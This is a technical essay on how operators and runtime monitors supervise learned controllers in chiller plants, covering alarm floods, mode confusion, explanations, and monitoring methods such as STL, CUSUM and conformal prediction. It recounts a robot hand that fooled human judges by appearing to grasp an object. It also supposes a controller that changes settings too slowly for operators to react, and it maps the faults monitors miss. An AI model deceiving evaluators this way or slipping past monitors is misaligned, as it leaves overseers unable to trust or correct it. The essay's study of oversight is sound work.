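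The harder objection to testing controllers together is that no one is in a position to test them all. An aircraft has a manufacturer responsible for the whole machine. A landlord can test the chillers and air handlers together before the tenants arrive, but not the battery a tenant installs the following year or the tariff the electricity company introduces after that. Tyszberowicz and Faitelson consider independently developed systems in a shared environment the most difficult case, and compare it to a patient whose doctors each prescribe a safe drug without knowing about the others. They call for regulation, as with medicines. In 2020 they knew of no harm from large systems interacting in this way, so the danger at that scale was a forecast. The evidence from heat pumps and air conditioners concerned equipment under one operator.

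## Why operators lose track of what the controller is doing

A learned controller that revises twelve setpoints every five minutes makes 3,456 decisions a day. An operator checking each one before the next batch arrived would have 25 seconds per setpoint, around the clock. Google stopped having operators vet each setpoint because the work was too laborious. Operators can still step in at any time, but that helps only if they can tell when they need to.

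Most of the controller's changes are small, so a bad one would be hard to spot among hundreds of harmless ones. Some harmless changes also look strange, because the controller sometimes tests unusual settings to learn their effects. An operator who sees only the chosen setting can't tell what effect the model predicted.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising a good automatic system is hard. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks tend to include the faults and odd conditions that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and the operator has to handle them without the daily practice that manual control used to provide.

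Controlling a process is partly a physical skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a novice. When the process starts to swing, that person can't easily tell whether a fault in the plant or their own correction is causing it.

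Operators also need time to build a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has just been called to the screen by an alarm has to act without that picture.

Watching continuously doesn't solve the problem either. Vigilance experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

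Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person cannot check in real time whether the computer is deciding correctly, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. An engineer can at least go back afterwards and follow the rules of a hand-written sequence of operations line by line, but cannot do this when ten neural networks score up to 100,000 candidates.

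The argument also applies to chiller plants, but the skills at risk there are choosing setpoints and knowing when to start another machine, because a learned supervisory controller takes over much of that work. Most operators have little manual skill with the valves to lose, since automatic loops already move them. The first operators to supervise a learned controller will remember how the plant behaved under the old rules, but their successors may not. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring the new automatic plants.

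In her paper she argues from earlier studies and plant experience, so she does not measure how much harm any of these effects does. Experiments in cockpits and simulators have since tested parts of her argument.

### Losing track of the mode

Wiener, who studied automated cockpits in the 1980s, found that pilots most often asked what the automation was doing, why it did that, and what it would do next. Part of the trouble was modes, the states of the automation that determine how it responds. Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as though the system were in a mode other than the one it is in.

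Nadine Sarter and David Woods, at Ohio State University, tested this with 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown in highly automated cockpits, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Sarter and Woods had already collected pilots' accounts of trouble with the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route, and built similar situations into the flight. They also questioned the pilots during quiet stretches, without stopping the simulation.

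Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, which sets engine power, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Of the four who did, one did not know why it was necessary.

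Later in the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the symbols for it disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to announce a fault. A later simulator study on the more automated Airbus A320 still found mode errors and surprises, and more opportunities for crews to intervene late or not at all.

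A chiller plant also has modes, so a setpoint of 45°F on the screen may come from the learned controller, an operator's manual entry, or the ordinary fallback rules. If an operator lowers a setpoint by hand but leaves the learned controller enabled, and the building management system lets the controller overwrite manual entries, the old value could be back five minutes later. An aircraft's autothrottle can similarly move the throttle levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back.

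Unlike a pilot, who can look up what each mode does, the operator of a learned controller has no manual describing how its policy changes. The policy may respond differently after its nightly retraining while the screen still shows "enabled".

### What passive watching does

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means, and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris studied how automation affects situation awareness. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach decisions. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed.

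People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The amount of control they had kept beforehand was a major factor in their loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working on the problem to receiving answers. This supports Bainbridge on an important point, since the harm began while everything still worked. But the study measured slower decisions on a navigation task, and a delay that matters to a pilot may matter much less to someone whose building takes an hour to warm up.

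The follow-up experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty participants and divided control into four jobs: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. When Google's system only recommended settings, operators still made the selection and carried it out. In the Trane trials, the computer did the last three jobs for every setting it controlled, which left people with the monitoring, the job that Bainbridge considered hardest to do well.

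Measuring situation awareness in a working control room is hard because stopping operators to question them changes what they know. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, handled a simulated tube rupture in a nuclear plant while instruments tracked their eyes and the simulator logged alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues argue in *Managing the unexpected* (2025) that eye trackers and similar devices are too intrusive for daily use. They look instead for signs of situation awareness in what the plant's computers already record, such as the alarms an operator acknowledges and the screens they open.

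### Too many alarms, or none

People cannot watch a quiet screen for long, so plants rely on alarms to alert them. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

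The figure of ten has a basis in how fast people work. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, cite recordings of operators in simulator training, who needed an average of about 49 seconds per alarm. Workload research suggests keeping people busy no more than 80% of the time. At that limit, one person can handle an alarm about every 61 seconds (49 ÷ 0.8), or roughly one a minute.

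That pace is for emergencies. In steady operation, the usual target is about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The learned controller makes 3,456 decisions a day, 24 times as many.

EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a British industry guide now in its fourth edition, is a common benchmark. The ratings below come from the 1999 edition as Reising and Montgomery present it. They filled two gaps in the ratings themselves (an average of 2 to 5 and a peak of 10 to 20).

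| Alarms in ten minutes | As an average in steady operation | As a peak after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
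| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive, and operators will probably abandon the alarm system |

Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and about a third met the target of less than one. At 24 of them, alarms peaked at more than 100 in ten minutes, and only two had peaks close to the recommended maximum of ten. The companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, so typical plants of the time were probably worse. The figures are more than twenty years old, and the IChemE Safety Centre warns that the targets suit large process plants with central control rooms and need adjusting elsewhere.

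Operators stop responding when alarms are too frequent. HPOG, an oil and gas group concerned with human performance, reports that the Longford gas plant in Australia, where an explosion killed two workers in 1998, had 300 to 400 alarms a day and 8,500 during one incident. Often a few faulty alarms go off far more than the rest. At a petrochemical plant that HPOG describes, nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, and the average rate fell by 26%.

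A learned controller can cause the opposite problem. An alarm goes off when a measurement passes a threshold. If the thresholds match the limits in the controller's filter, the controller chooses settings that don't set off the alarms. The lack of alarms then gives operators no information about measurements that nobody listed, such as the temperature in the hot-wing example.

A controller that saves energy by holding the supply water just below its temperature limit can set off needless alarms. When the margin is smaller than the sensor's noise, the reading repeatedly crosses the limit and drops back, producing what engineers call a chattering alarm. An irritated operator might then suppress the alarm for a few hours, during which it would not warn anyone if the water really did get too warm.

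### Strange actions and normal readings

Deciding whether a controller's odd behavior is wrong can take more knowledge than noticing it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played move 37 of a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol on a part of the board where players learn not to make such a move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Go players were so shocked that they thought the person placing the stones might have made a mistake. The move helped win the game, and professionals now study moves like it.

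A cooling plant has no final score to show who was right, as a game of Go does within hours. The effect of one setting mixes with the effects of the weather and everything else that changed that afternoon. The 47°F chiller setpoint would have looked the same on the screen whether it was a clever saving or a breach of the limit. An operator who cancels every surprising action loses much of the benefit the owner paid for, but after seeing twenty surprises turn out well, an operator will probably allow the next one.

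Normal readings can also mislead operators. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until it is no longer able to. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, makes a similar point about sensors that drift slowly. Operators may not notice the problem until the controller has reached the end of its range or begun to oscillate.

To see how much a good controller can hide, take a plant with three chillers that can each supply 400 tons of cooling, and a building that needs 900. Each runs at 300. Scale then builds up in one of them and its capacity falls. The controller shifts load to the other two, which can supply 800 tons between them, so the supply water stays at 45°F until the failing machine can no longer manage 100 tons. By then it has lost three quarters of its capacity, and the temperature has not moved. (The numbers are invented.)

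The energy use and the load on the two healthy machines would reveal the fault, if someone looked at them. Ordinary control hides faults like this too, but a controller that retrains every day can also hide them from an engineer who compares its model's predictions with the readings. The model gradually learns how the weakened chiller behaves, so its predictions keep matching the readings. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should also monitor the measurements for unusual movements, and that they should fail obviously instead of getting slowly worse.

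### The hand that seemed to hold the object

A controller can also learn to produce a misleading picture if its reward depends on how people judge that picture. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects without writing a reward for grasping. The program began with random movements. From time to time, a person watched two short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and the program used these choices to work out what to reward.

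The judges saw the scene from a single camera. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding something it had not touched. This required none of the fine control that a real grasp needs. The hand learned it without any instruction to deceive, because the training favoured whatever the judges preferred, and from that angle they could not tell the difference.

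The researchers corrected the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier for the evaluators to judge. A plant operator's view can sometimes be improved in the same way, for instance by adding a sensor in the wing that the dashboard leaves out. But the fix depended on someone first noticing that the grasp was false and knowing that depth was the missing information.

The controllers in the building trials did not learn from operators' approval, so this failure could not have occurred there. It could occur if a designer counted every manual override as a penalty. The controller could then improve its score by making the building more comfortable, but also by changing settings too gradually for anyone to react.

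### AI advisers in the control room

Companies increasingly offer a second AI system to help people understand the plant. Amazu and colleagues ran the best recent test of such an adviser in process control, using a simulated formaldehyde factory. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87 of them. One group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. A second had prioritised alarms, a third also had its procedures on screen, and a fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

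Each person dealt with three faults. In the two simpler ones, people with the adviser reacted and recovered faster than those who had only the on-screen procedures, and they saw fewer alarms. The third was a cooling fault that set off an alarm flood and threatened to overheat the reactor. The adviser made no clear difference to the outcome of that fault, although people who had it acknowledged more alarms.

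Prioritising the alarms did seem to help in the flood. Significantly fewer people let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). That result could be due to chance, because Amazu and colleagues made about thirty comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach that level by chance alone. With 21 people in each of the last two groups, the trial could also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from the adviser.

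Even the good results do not fully cover plants under learned control. The adviser helped people respond to equipment faults, but it did not help them judge whether another learned system was choosing sensible setpoints. The participants were also students in a simulator, whose attention had not been dulled by years of uneventful shifts.

Wrong advice from an AI system can make people less accurate. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), individuals were right 87.1% of the time when the advice was correct and instant, but only 50.2% of the time when it was deliberately misleading and the workload was high. When answers were pooled in simulated teams of eight, accuracy was 99.0% with correct advice but only 74.15% with misleading advice, because the same false cue pushed many members towards the same mistake. A second operator at the same screen may therefore add little protection.

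Checking a computer's advice also takes time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based support tools in a power-grid control room, which suggests actions but leaves operators in full control. The framework recommends introducing such tools in small steps so that operators can learn how far to trust them.

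### Explanations and trust

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between a language model's plans with explanations and those without. Trust in a conventional planning program rose from 5.68 to 6.27 after people had used it. The study's interpretation is that people mainly cared whether the plans were correct.

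More trust would not necessarily have been better. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, says that operators misuse a system when they trust it more than its abilities justify, and stop using it when they trust it less. It reports that some disable advanced process control because they do not understand its actions. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual.

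A useful explanation would increase trust in good actions and reduce it in bad ones, so a study has to measure the two effects separately. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), about detecting attacks on drones, does this by recording each person's decision before and after they see the AI system's advice. Suppose a person is right at first and the advice is wrong in 20 cases. If they keep their own answer in 16 of them, their self-reliance is 80%. If a fluent explanation lowers that number to 10, it has made wrong advice more persuasive, even if the person reports understanding the system better.

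Many questionnaires would fail to detect that an operator has lost track of what a controller is doing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people and predicts that those who receive explanations will trust the agent more and identify the causes of its failures more accurately. Identifying failures matters much more to an operator than trust, because the operator has to notice that a controller is wrong before deciding whether to overrule it.

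### Showing the next step, comparing and practising

A display can also answer Wiener's third question by showing the controller's next action and its predicted result. For a chiller plant, the display could read "supply water to 47°F in five minutes, expected reading 45°F, expected saving 6 kW". Sarter and Woods recommended clearer indications of what the automation is doing and will do next. Their experiment showed that pilots badly needed these indications, but it did not test a new display.

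Publishing predictions also exposes their errors. In one case in the biopharmaceutical review, users often noticed that a model's predictions did not match the actual state of a battery, and trusted the model less. If the model was poor, they were right to. But an operator who expects every prediction to be exact may reject a controller whose errors are small and harmless.

Comparison with the conventional controller would be easy to add, because the old sequence of operations can calculate its own settings from the same sensor readings without sending them anywhere. The screen could then show only the settings that differ. If a tenth of them differed, the operator would still have about 346 a day to review. The savings come from departing from the old rules, so the list would include the learned controller's best settings as well as its mistakes. A sensor that reads 2°F low would also give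 both controllers the same wrong temperature, so comparing them might not reveal the error. Luo and colleagues' engineers found comparison useful for tracing limits that were too strict, but this doesn't show that a busy operator would catch a bad setpoint with it.

Bainbridge suggested, more radically, that when a person must check the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. A plant could do this by letting the learned controller change three settings an hour instead of twelve every five minutes, which would cut the daily total from 3,456 changes to 72. The plant would probably lose some of the savings, and could find out how much only by trying it.

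Operators also come to trust a tool by using it. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic controllers in the UK, found that they keep refining their sense of which tools to rely on, and where, during ordinary work, and that this informal learning matters as much as formal training. Frequent retraining of a learned controller undermines this informal learning, because what an operator has learned about the controller may no longer be true a few months later.

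The oldest remedy is practice without the controller. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical. For a chiller plant, the useful exercise is choosing setpoints and deciding which machines to run. Running the plant on its ordinary rules on alternate days, as in the Trane trials, keeps operators familiar with how it behaves without the learned controller, but they don't practise making these choices because the rules determine the settings.

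Experience helped the pilots with routine tasks. Five of the six pilots in training at some point entered a new target and forgot to switch on the mode that would follow it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced ones. But most of the 20 still got the aborted takeoff wrong, because ordinary flying seldom includes one. Practice therefore has to cover rare events, and since no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosing faults. She also pointed out that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

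## Detecting departures while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a plant's measurements and commands as they arrive and raises an alarm when they depart from a reference. It can check 3,456 setpoints a day, which no operator can do. The reference may be a written rule, a physical model of the plant, a record of past operation or a learned estimate of risk, and which one is used largely determines the faults the monitor can catch.

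### Written rules

Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for rules about measurements that change over time. In STL, "water temperature always stays at or below 45°F" for 20 minutes becomes $\Box_{[0,20]}(T\le 45)$, where the box stands for "always". Later work, notably by Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, added a margin, which shows how far the plant is from breaking the rule:

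$$\rho=\min_t\,(45-T_t)$$

For five readings, the calculation looks like this:

| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature $T$, °F | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 45.3 | 44.7 |
| $45-T$ | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The smallest margin is −0.3, so the plant broke the rule by 0.3°F at worst. A positive margin means the plant kept the rule, and a margin of exactly zero is inconclusive, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). A learned controller that saves energy by holding the water at its limit keeps the margin near zero all day, so a small margin is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

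A brief rise of 0.3°F may not matter, and STL can allow for that. A rule could require water warmer than 45°F to return to 45°F or below within ten minutes. At each moment, the monitor takes the largest value of $45-T$ over the next ten minutes, and the margin is the smallest of these values. The water had cooled to 44.7°F five minutes after the peak, so the plant kept this rule over the first 15 minutes, with a margin of 0.3°F.

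*MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks such rules as readings arrive. It can report a violation of the "always" rule at minute 15, but it cannot confirm that a plant kept the rule until minute 20. Until then, it can give a range for the final margin. If the water cannot get warmer than 60°F, the range after the first two readings runs from −15 to 0.6, and its upper end can only fall. In a simulated incubator, a rule required the temperature to recover within 360 seconds of falling to its minimum. The program detected the violation after the lid opened. Each reading took less than a microsecond to process.

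### Physical models

In the earlier example of three chillers, scale built up in one machine while the other two kept the supply water at 45°F. A rule about water temperature would not detect the scale, but a physical model could. Suppose the model predicts that a clean chiller needs 180 kW to deliver 300 tons of cooling, and the meter shows 192 kW. The 12 kW difference is the *residual*. The model has to stay fixed, because one that retrains every day would learn how the dirty chiller behaves and the residual would shrink.

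Residuals jump around even in a healthy plant, so a monitor should respond to a difference that persists. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this by adding up the excess:

$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the residual, which averages zero in a healthy plant, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With $k$ set to 5 kW and an alarm threshold of 30, the alarm goes off at the seventh check below.

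| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, kW | 3 | −4 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 20 | 26 | 34 |

A single unusual residual of 20 kW would raise the sum only to 15, and the sum would then fall back to zero. CUSUM therefore suits lasting shifts better than isolated events, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a comparison of detectors for learned controllers.

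An alarm can also use one threshold to start and a lower one to stop, which keeps it from switching rapidly on and off. In *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026), the fault-finding program starts when a pressure differs from its predicted value by 0.02 bar and stops when the difference falls to within 0.01 bar.

Model-based monitors detect some chiller faults far better than others. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026), a review of earlier tests, lists one that detected 100% of cases of air or other gases in the refrigerant, 69% of cases of condenser fouling and 20% of cases of excess oil. The original study's false-alarm rate is hard to interpret because the study does not make clear what the rate is a percentage of.

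A monitor can also raise an alarm about a fault that hardly matters. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated 20 zones with drifting carbon dioxide sensors for 30 days. The controller increased ventilation when a sensor read 1,000 parts per million or more. At eight times the normal drift, in 7% of steps it made a different decision from a controller given the true values, yet air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed.

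That result is less reassuring than it looks, because control made little difference even with accurate readings. Even with normal drift, the controller that had the true values left carbon dioxide above the threshold 41% of the time, against 48% with no control. A sensor's error would affect the building much more if the controller pushed a reading right up to its limit, as in the 47°F example.

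### Unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can also work without a rule or a physical model, by measuring how far current conditions are from those in past data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Its square is

$$d^2=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $x$ is the current set of measurements, $\mu$ is their average in the data, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and how they vary together.

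Outdoor temperature and cooling load usually rise together. If their correlation is 0.9 and both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, $d^2$ is about 2.4. If the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the load is 1.5 below, $d^2$ is 45, although neither measurement is unusual alone. A hot public holiday, when the building is almost empty, could produce these readings even if the plant is running well. An alarm based on $d^2$ is therefore a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence that something is wrong.

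A monitor could also raise an alarm when the predictions of an ensemble differ widely. Luo and colleagues' controller already used the disagreement among its ten networks to choose settings cautiously. However, *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) notes that this disagreement does not by itself distinguish ordinary noise from a real change in conditions. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If the main temperature sensor has always read 2°F low, all ten will closely agree on its wrong reading.

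Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a learned controller for a simulated lunar lander, using nine kinds of disturbance. Several detectors were good at finding corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responded to commands remained difficult to detect. A worn pump that moves less water for the same command is similarly difficult to detect, because each reading can look normal. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared detection methods. Prediction error scored best when the usual relationships between measurements broke down, and summary statistics of recent readings scored best when the system's dynamics changed. Since different methods were best for different faults, a plant would probably need more than one detector.

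If a monitor updates its reference data every night, it will soon treat a controller's new odd behaviour as familiar. Freezing the reference data avoids this, but a monitor with only summer data will then flag most of autumn as unusual.

### Conformal prediction

An alarm that sounds only after a limit is crossed may come too late to prevent harm, as Fisman and Sudit (2025) observe in *Runtime Consultants*. A monitor can act earlier by checking a prediction, provided it has an estimate of how wrong the prediction might be. Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a range with a stated probability of containing the next measurement.

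Suppose a model predicts each day's highest supply-water temperature. Engineers compare its predictions with the readings on 99 days that they kept out of its training, and sort the 99 errors by size. For a band that should fail at most 5% of the time, they take error number

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.95\rceil=95$$

where $n$ is the number of days and $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8°F, the next day's reading should fall within 0.8°F of the prediction with a probability of at least 95%. A prediction of 44.0°F then allows for water as warm as 44.8°F, which leaves a margin of 0.2 under the STL rule. A prediction of 44.5°F allows for 45.3°F, a worst-case margin of −0.3, and the monitor can raise the alarm while the water is still cold enough. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) combines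 the two methods in this way.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the band will then be wide. The errors must be *exchangeable*, meaning that the 99 old errors and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, 95 of which are inside the band.

This assumption may not hold in a working plant, because the seasons change, technicians recalibrate sensors, and consecutive readings resemble each other. The controller can also break it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee, because the new margins change how the controllers act and therefore the errors that follow.

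A search over 100,000 settings makes this worse. The controller looks for the cheapest setting that passes the filter, so it will tend to choose settings for which the model's predicted water temperature is too low. Errors measured while the plant ran on the old rules would probably understate the errors on those settings. Engineers should therefore calibrate the band on days when the learned controller was in charge, and repeat this as its model changes.

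Researchers have proposed two corrections for changed conditions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* widens the band according to how much conditions may have changed, and *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) weights the old data to match the new conditions. Both require a reasonably good estimate of the change. Even when the assumption holds, the 95% guarantee is an average over all days, so the band could fail on all of the hottest days and still meet it.

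### Learned estimates of risk

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) built monitors that estimate how likely a system is to break a safety rule within a set number of steps. The monitors use a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states that the monitor cannot observe directly. For example, a pump might be healthy or failing, and both states can produce the same flow reading. The monitor calculates how likely each state is from the readings so far, then uses those probabilities to estimate the chance of a violation.

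An ordinary model of this kind stores one probability for each move between states, even if it rests on very few examples. Skurka and colleagues store a range instead. When new data fit the current range, they update its two ends with

$$\text{low}\leftarrow\frac{n\cdot\text{low}+k}{n+N},\qquad \text{high}\leftarrow\frac{n\cdot\text{high}+k}{n+N}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the system left the state, $k$ is the number of times it went to the particular next state, and $n$ is the weight of the old range. Start with a range of 1% to 99% and a weight of 10. If the pump leaves the "failing" state 40 times and stops completely on two of them, the range becomes 4.2% to 23.8%, while an ordinary model stores 5%. After 4,000 departures and 200 stoppages, the range would be 5.0% to 5.2%.

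The monitor always uses the most dangerous probabilities that the ranges permit, so it tends to overestimate the risk where data are scarce. During training, the program collects more simulated runs from situations where the resulting risk estimates are too wide.

Skurka and colleagues compared these monitors with an ideal one that had the exact probabilities, mostly in simulations of an aircraft landing on a runway with traffic and of one robot avoiding another. In one of the robot tests, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the model with ranges almost always overestimated it. On the small and medium-sized problems, the monitors with ranges missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, except in a game of snakes and ladders where the learner did not receive all the relevant variables. They raised about as many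 false alarms as the ideal monitor. A simple regression and a monitor based on conformal prediction were much less accurate, but the conformal method was designed for systems without random behaviour, which put it at a disadvantage in these tests.

The approach is not yet easy to apply to a chiller plant. On a problem with 10,760 states, every method gave results far from the ideal, and computation on a problem with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. Dividing each of a plant's 50 measurements into three levels would give about $7\times10^{23}$ combinations, so engineers would have to choose a few variables and could leave out the one that mattered. The learner also needs runs in which the true state is known, and these are usually available only from a simulator.

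Robotics researchers train monitors to recognise signs of failure while a robot works, unlike the VLA start gate, which checks only once. *FailureSpot* (2026) gives each moment a failure score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that varies during the task. It sets that threshold from successful runs, so it shares the weakness of other conformal methods when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes.

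### False alarms and delay

A monitor that checks a plant every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If 1% of checks on a healthy plant give a false alarm, the operator gets an average of 2.88 false alarms a day. If a real departure occurs once a month and the monitor catches it, that is about 86 false alarms for each true one. With a separate monitor for each of the 24 measurements that had limits in the Trane trials, the same rate would give about 69 false alarms a day.

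Waiting for several positive checks in a row sharply reduces the number of false alarms. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that errors on successive checks are independent and that each check has an 80% chance of catching a real departure.

| Alarm requires | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a real departure |
|---|---|---|
| One positive check | 8 hours | 6 minutes |
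| Two in a row | 35 days | 14 minutes |
| Three in a row | 9.6 years | 24 minutes |

The figures in the middle column are too optimistic for a real plant, because the causes of false alarms usually last longer than five minutes. If one false result is followed by another half the time, false pairs will occur about 1.4 times a day instead of once every 35 days. Like waiting, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains. In the chiller example, a CUSUM threshold of 15 would have triggered the alarm ten minutes earlier than the threshold of 30 did, but a single residual of 21 kW would also have triggered it.

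A ten-minute delay matters far more next to a moving robot arm than in a chiller plant. The right balance also depends on what happens after the alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared different responses for two simulated robot policies by saving the state of the simulator and the robot at regular points, then restarting from each point with each response. One policy failed 66 times on one set of tasks. In 14 of those failures, there was a point from which the policy still had about an even chance of success if it carried on. That number rose to 34 when the policy could also back away and try again.

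They then calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot after an alarm was worthwhile. Suppose 10% of attempts fail, and catching a failure early saves a fifth of what a needless reset costs. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.2}{0.9\times 1}\approx 2.2\%$$

Under the time penalties that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used, even a monitor that recognised every failure instantly would be worth using only if it gave false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. None of the real monitors they tested was better than never intervening, although most had done well on the usual measures of accuracy and timing. The penalties counted only time, so many more false alarms would be worth accepting where a failure can injure someone.

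### What no monitor can see

Every kind of monitor has difficulty detecting two of the earlier examples, the wing that overheats although nobody set a temperature limit for it and the main sensor that reads 2°F low.

| Monitor | Overheated wing | Main sensor reads 2°F low |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | No alarm without a rule for that wing | No alarm, because the reading meets the limit |
| Physical model | No alarm unless the model covers that wing | May show that two sensors disagree, but not which is wrong |
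| Distance from past data | Might notice unusually low pipe pressure | No alarm if the sensor was already wrong in the data |
| Learned risk | No alarm if training did not count a hot wing as unsafe | Underestimates the risk |

More computing power would not help in the first case, because someone has to decide that the wing's temperature matters and put a sensor there. In the second case, writing the monitor's code independently of the controller's does not help if both rely on the same faulty sensor.

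In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a study of learned control in mobile radio networks, Al-Eryani (2026) proves how much independent measurement a monitor needs. The proof assumes that up to $q$ measurement channels may report false values and that nobody knows which. A monitor that interrupts the controller only when necessary can then guarantee safety only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be calculated after any $2q$ channels are removed.

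For a water pipe where one sensor may be wrong, $q$ is 1. Two thermometers fail the test because removing both leaves no reading, and when they disagree, either could be right. Three pass because the two accurate ones will agree with each other and not with the third. Three is therefore the minimum, and a third thermometer would have settled the 47°F case. If all three share the same calibration error, though, $q$ is 3 and the extra sensors add no protection.

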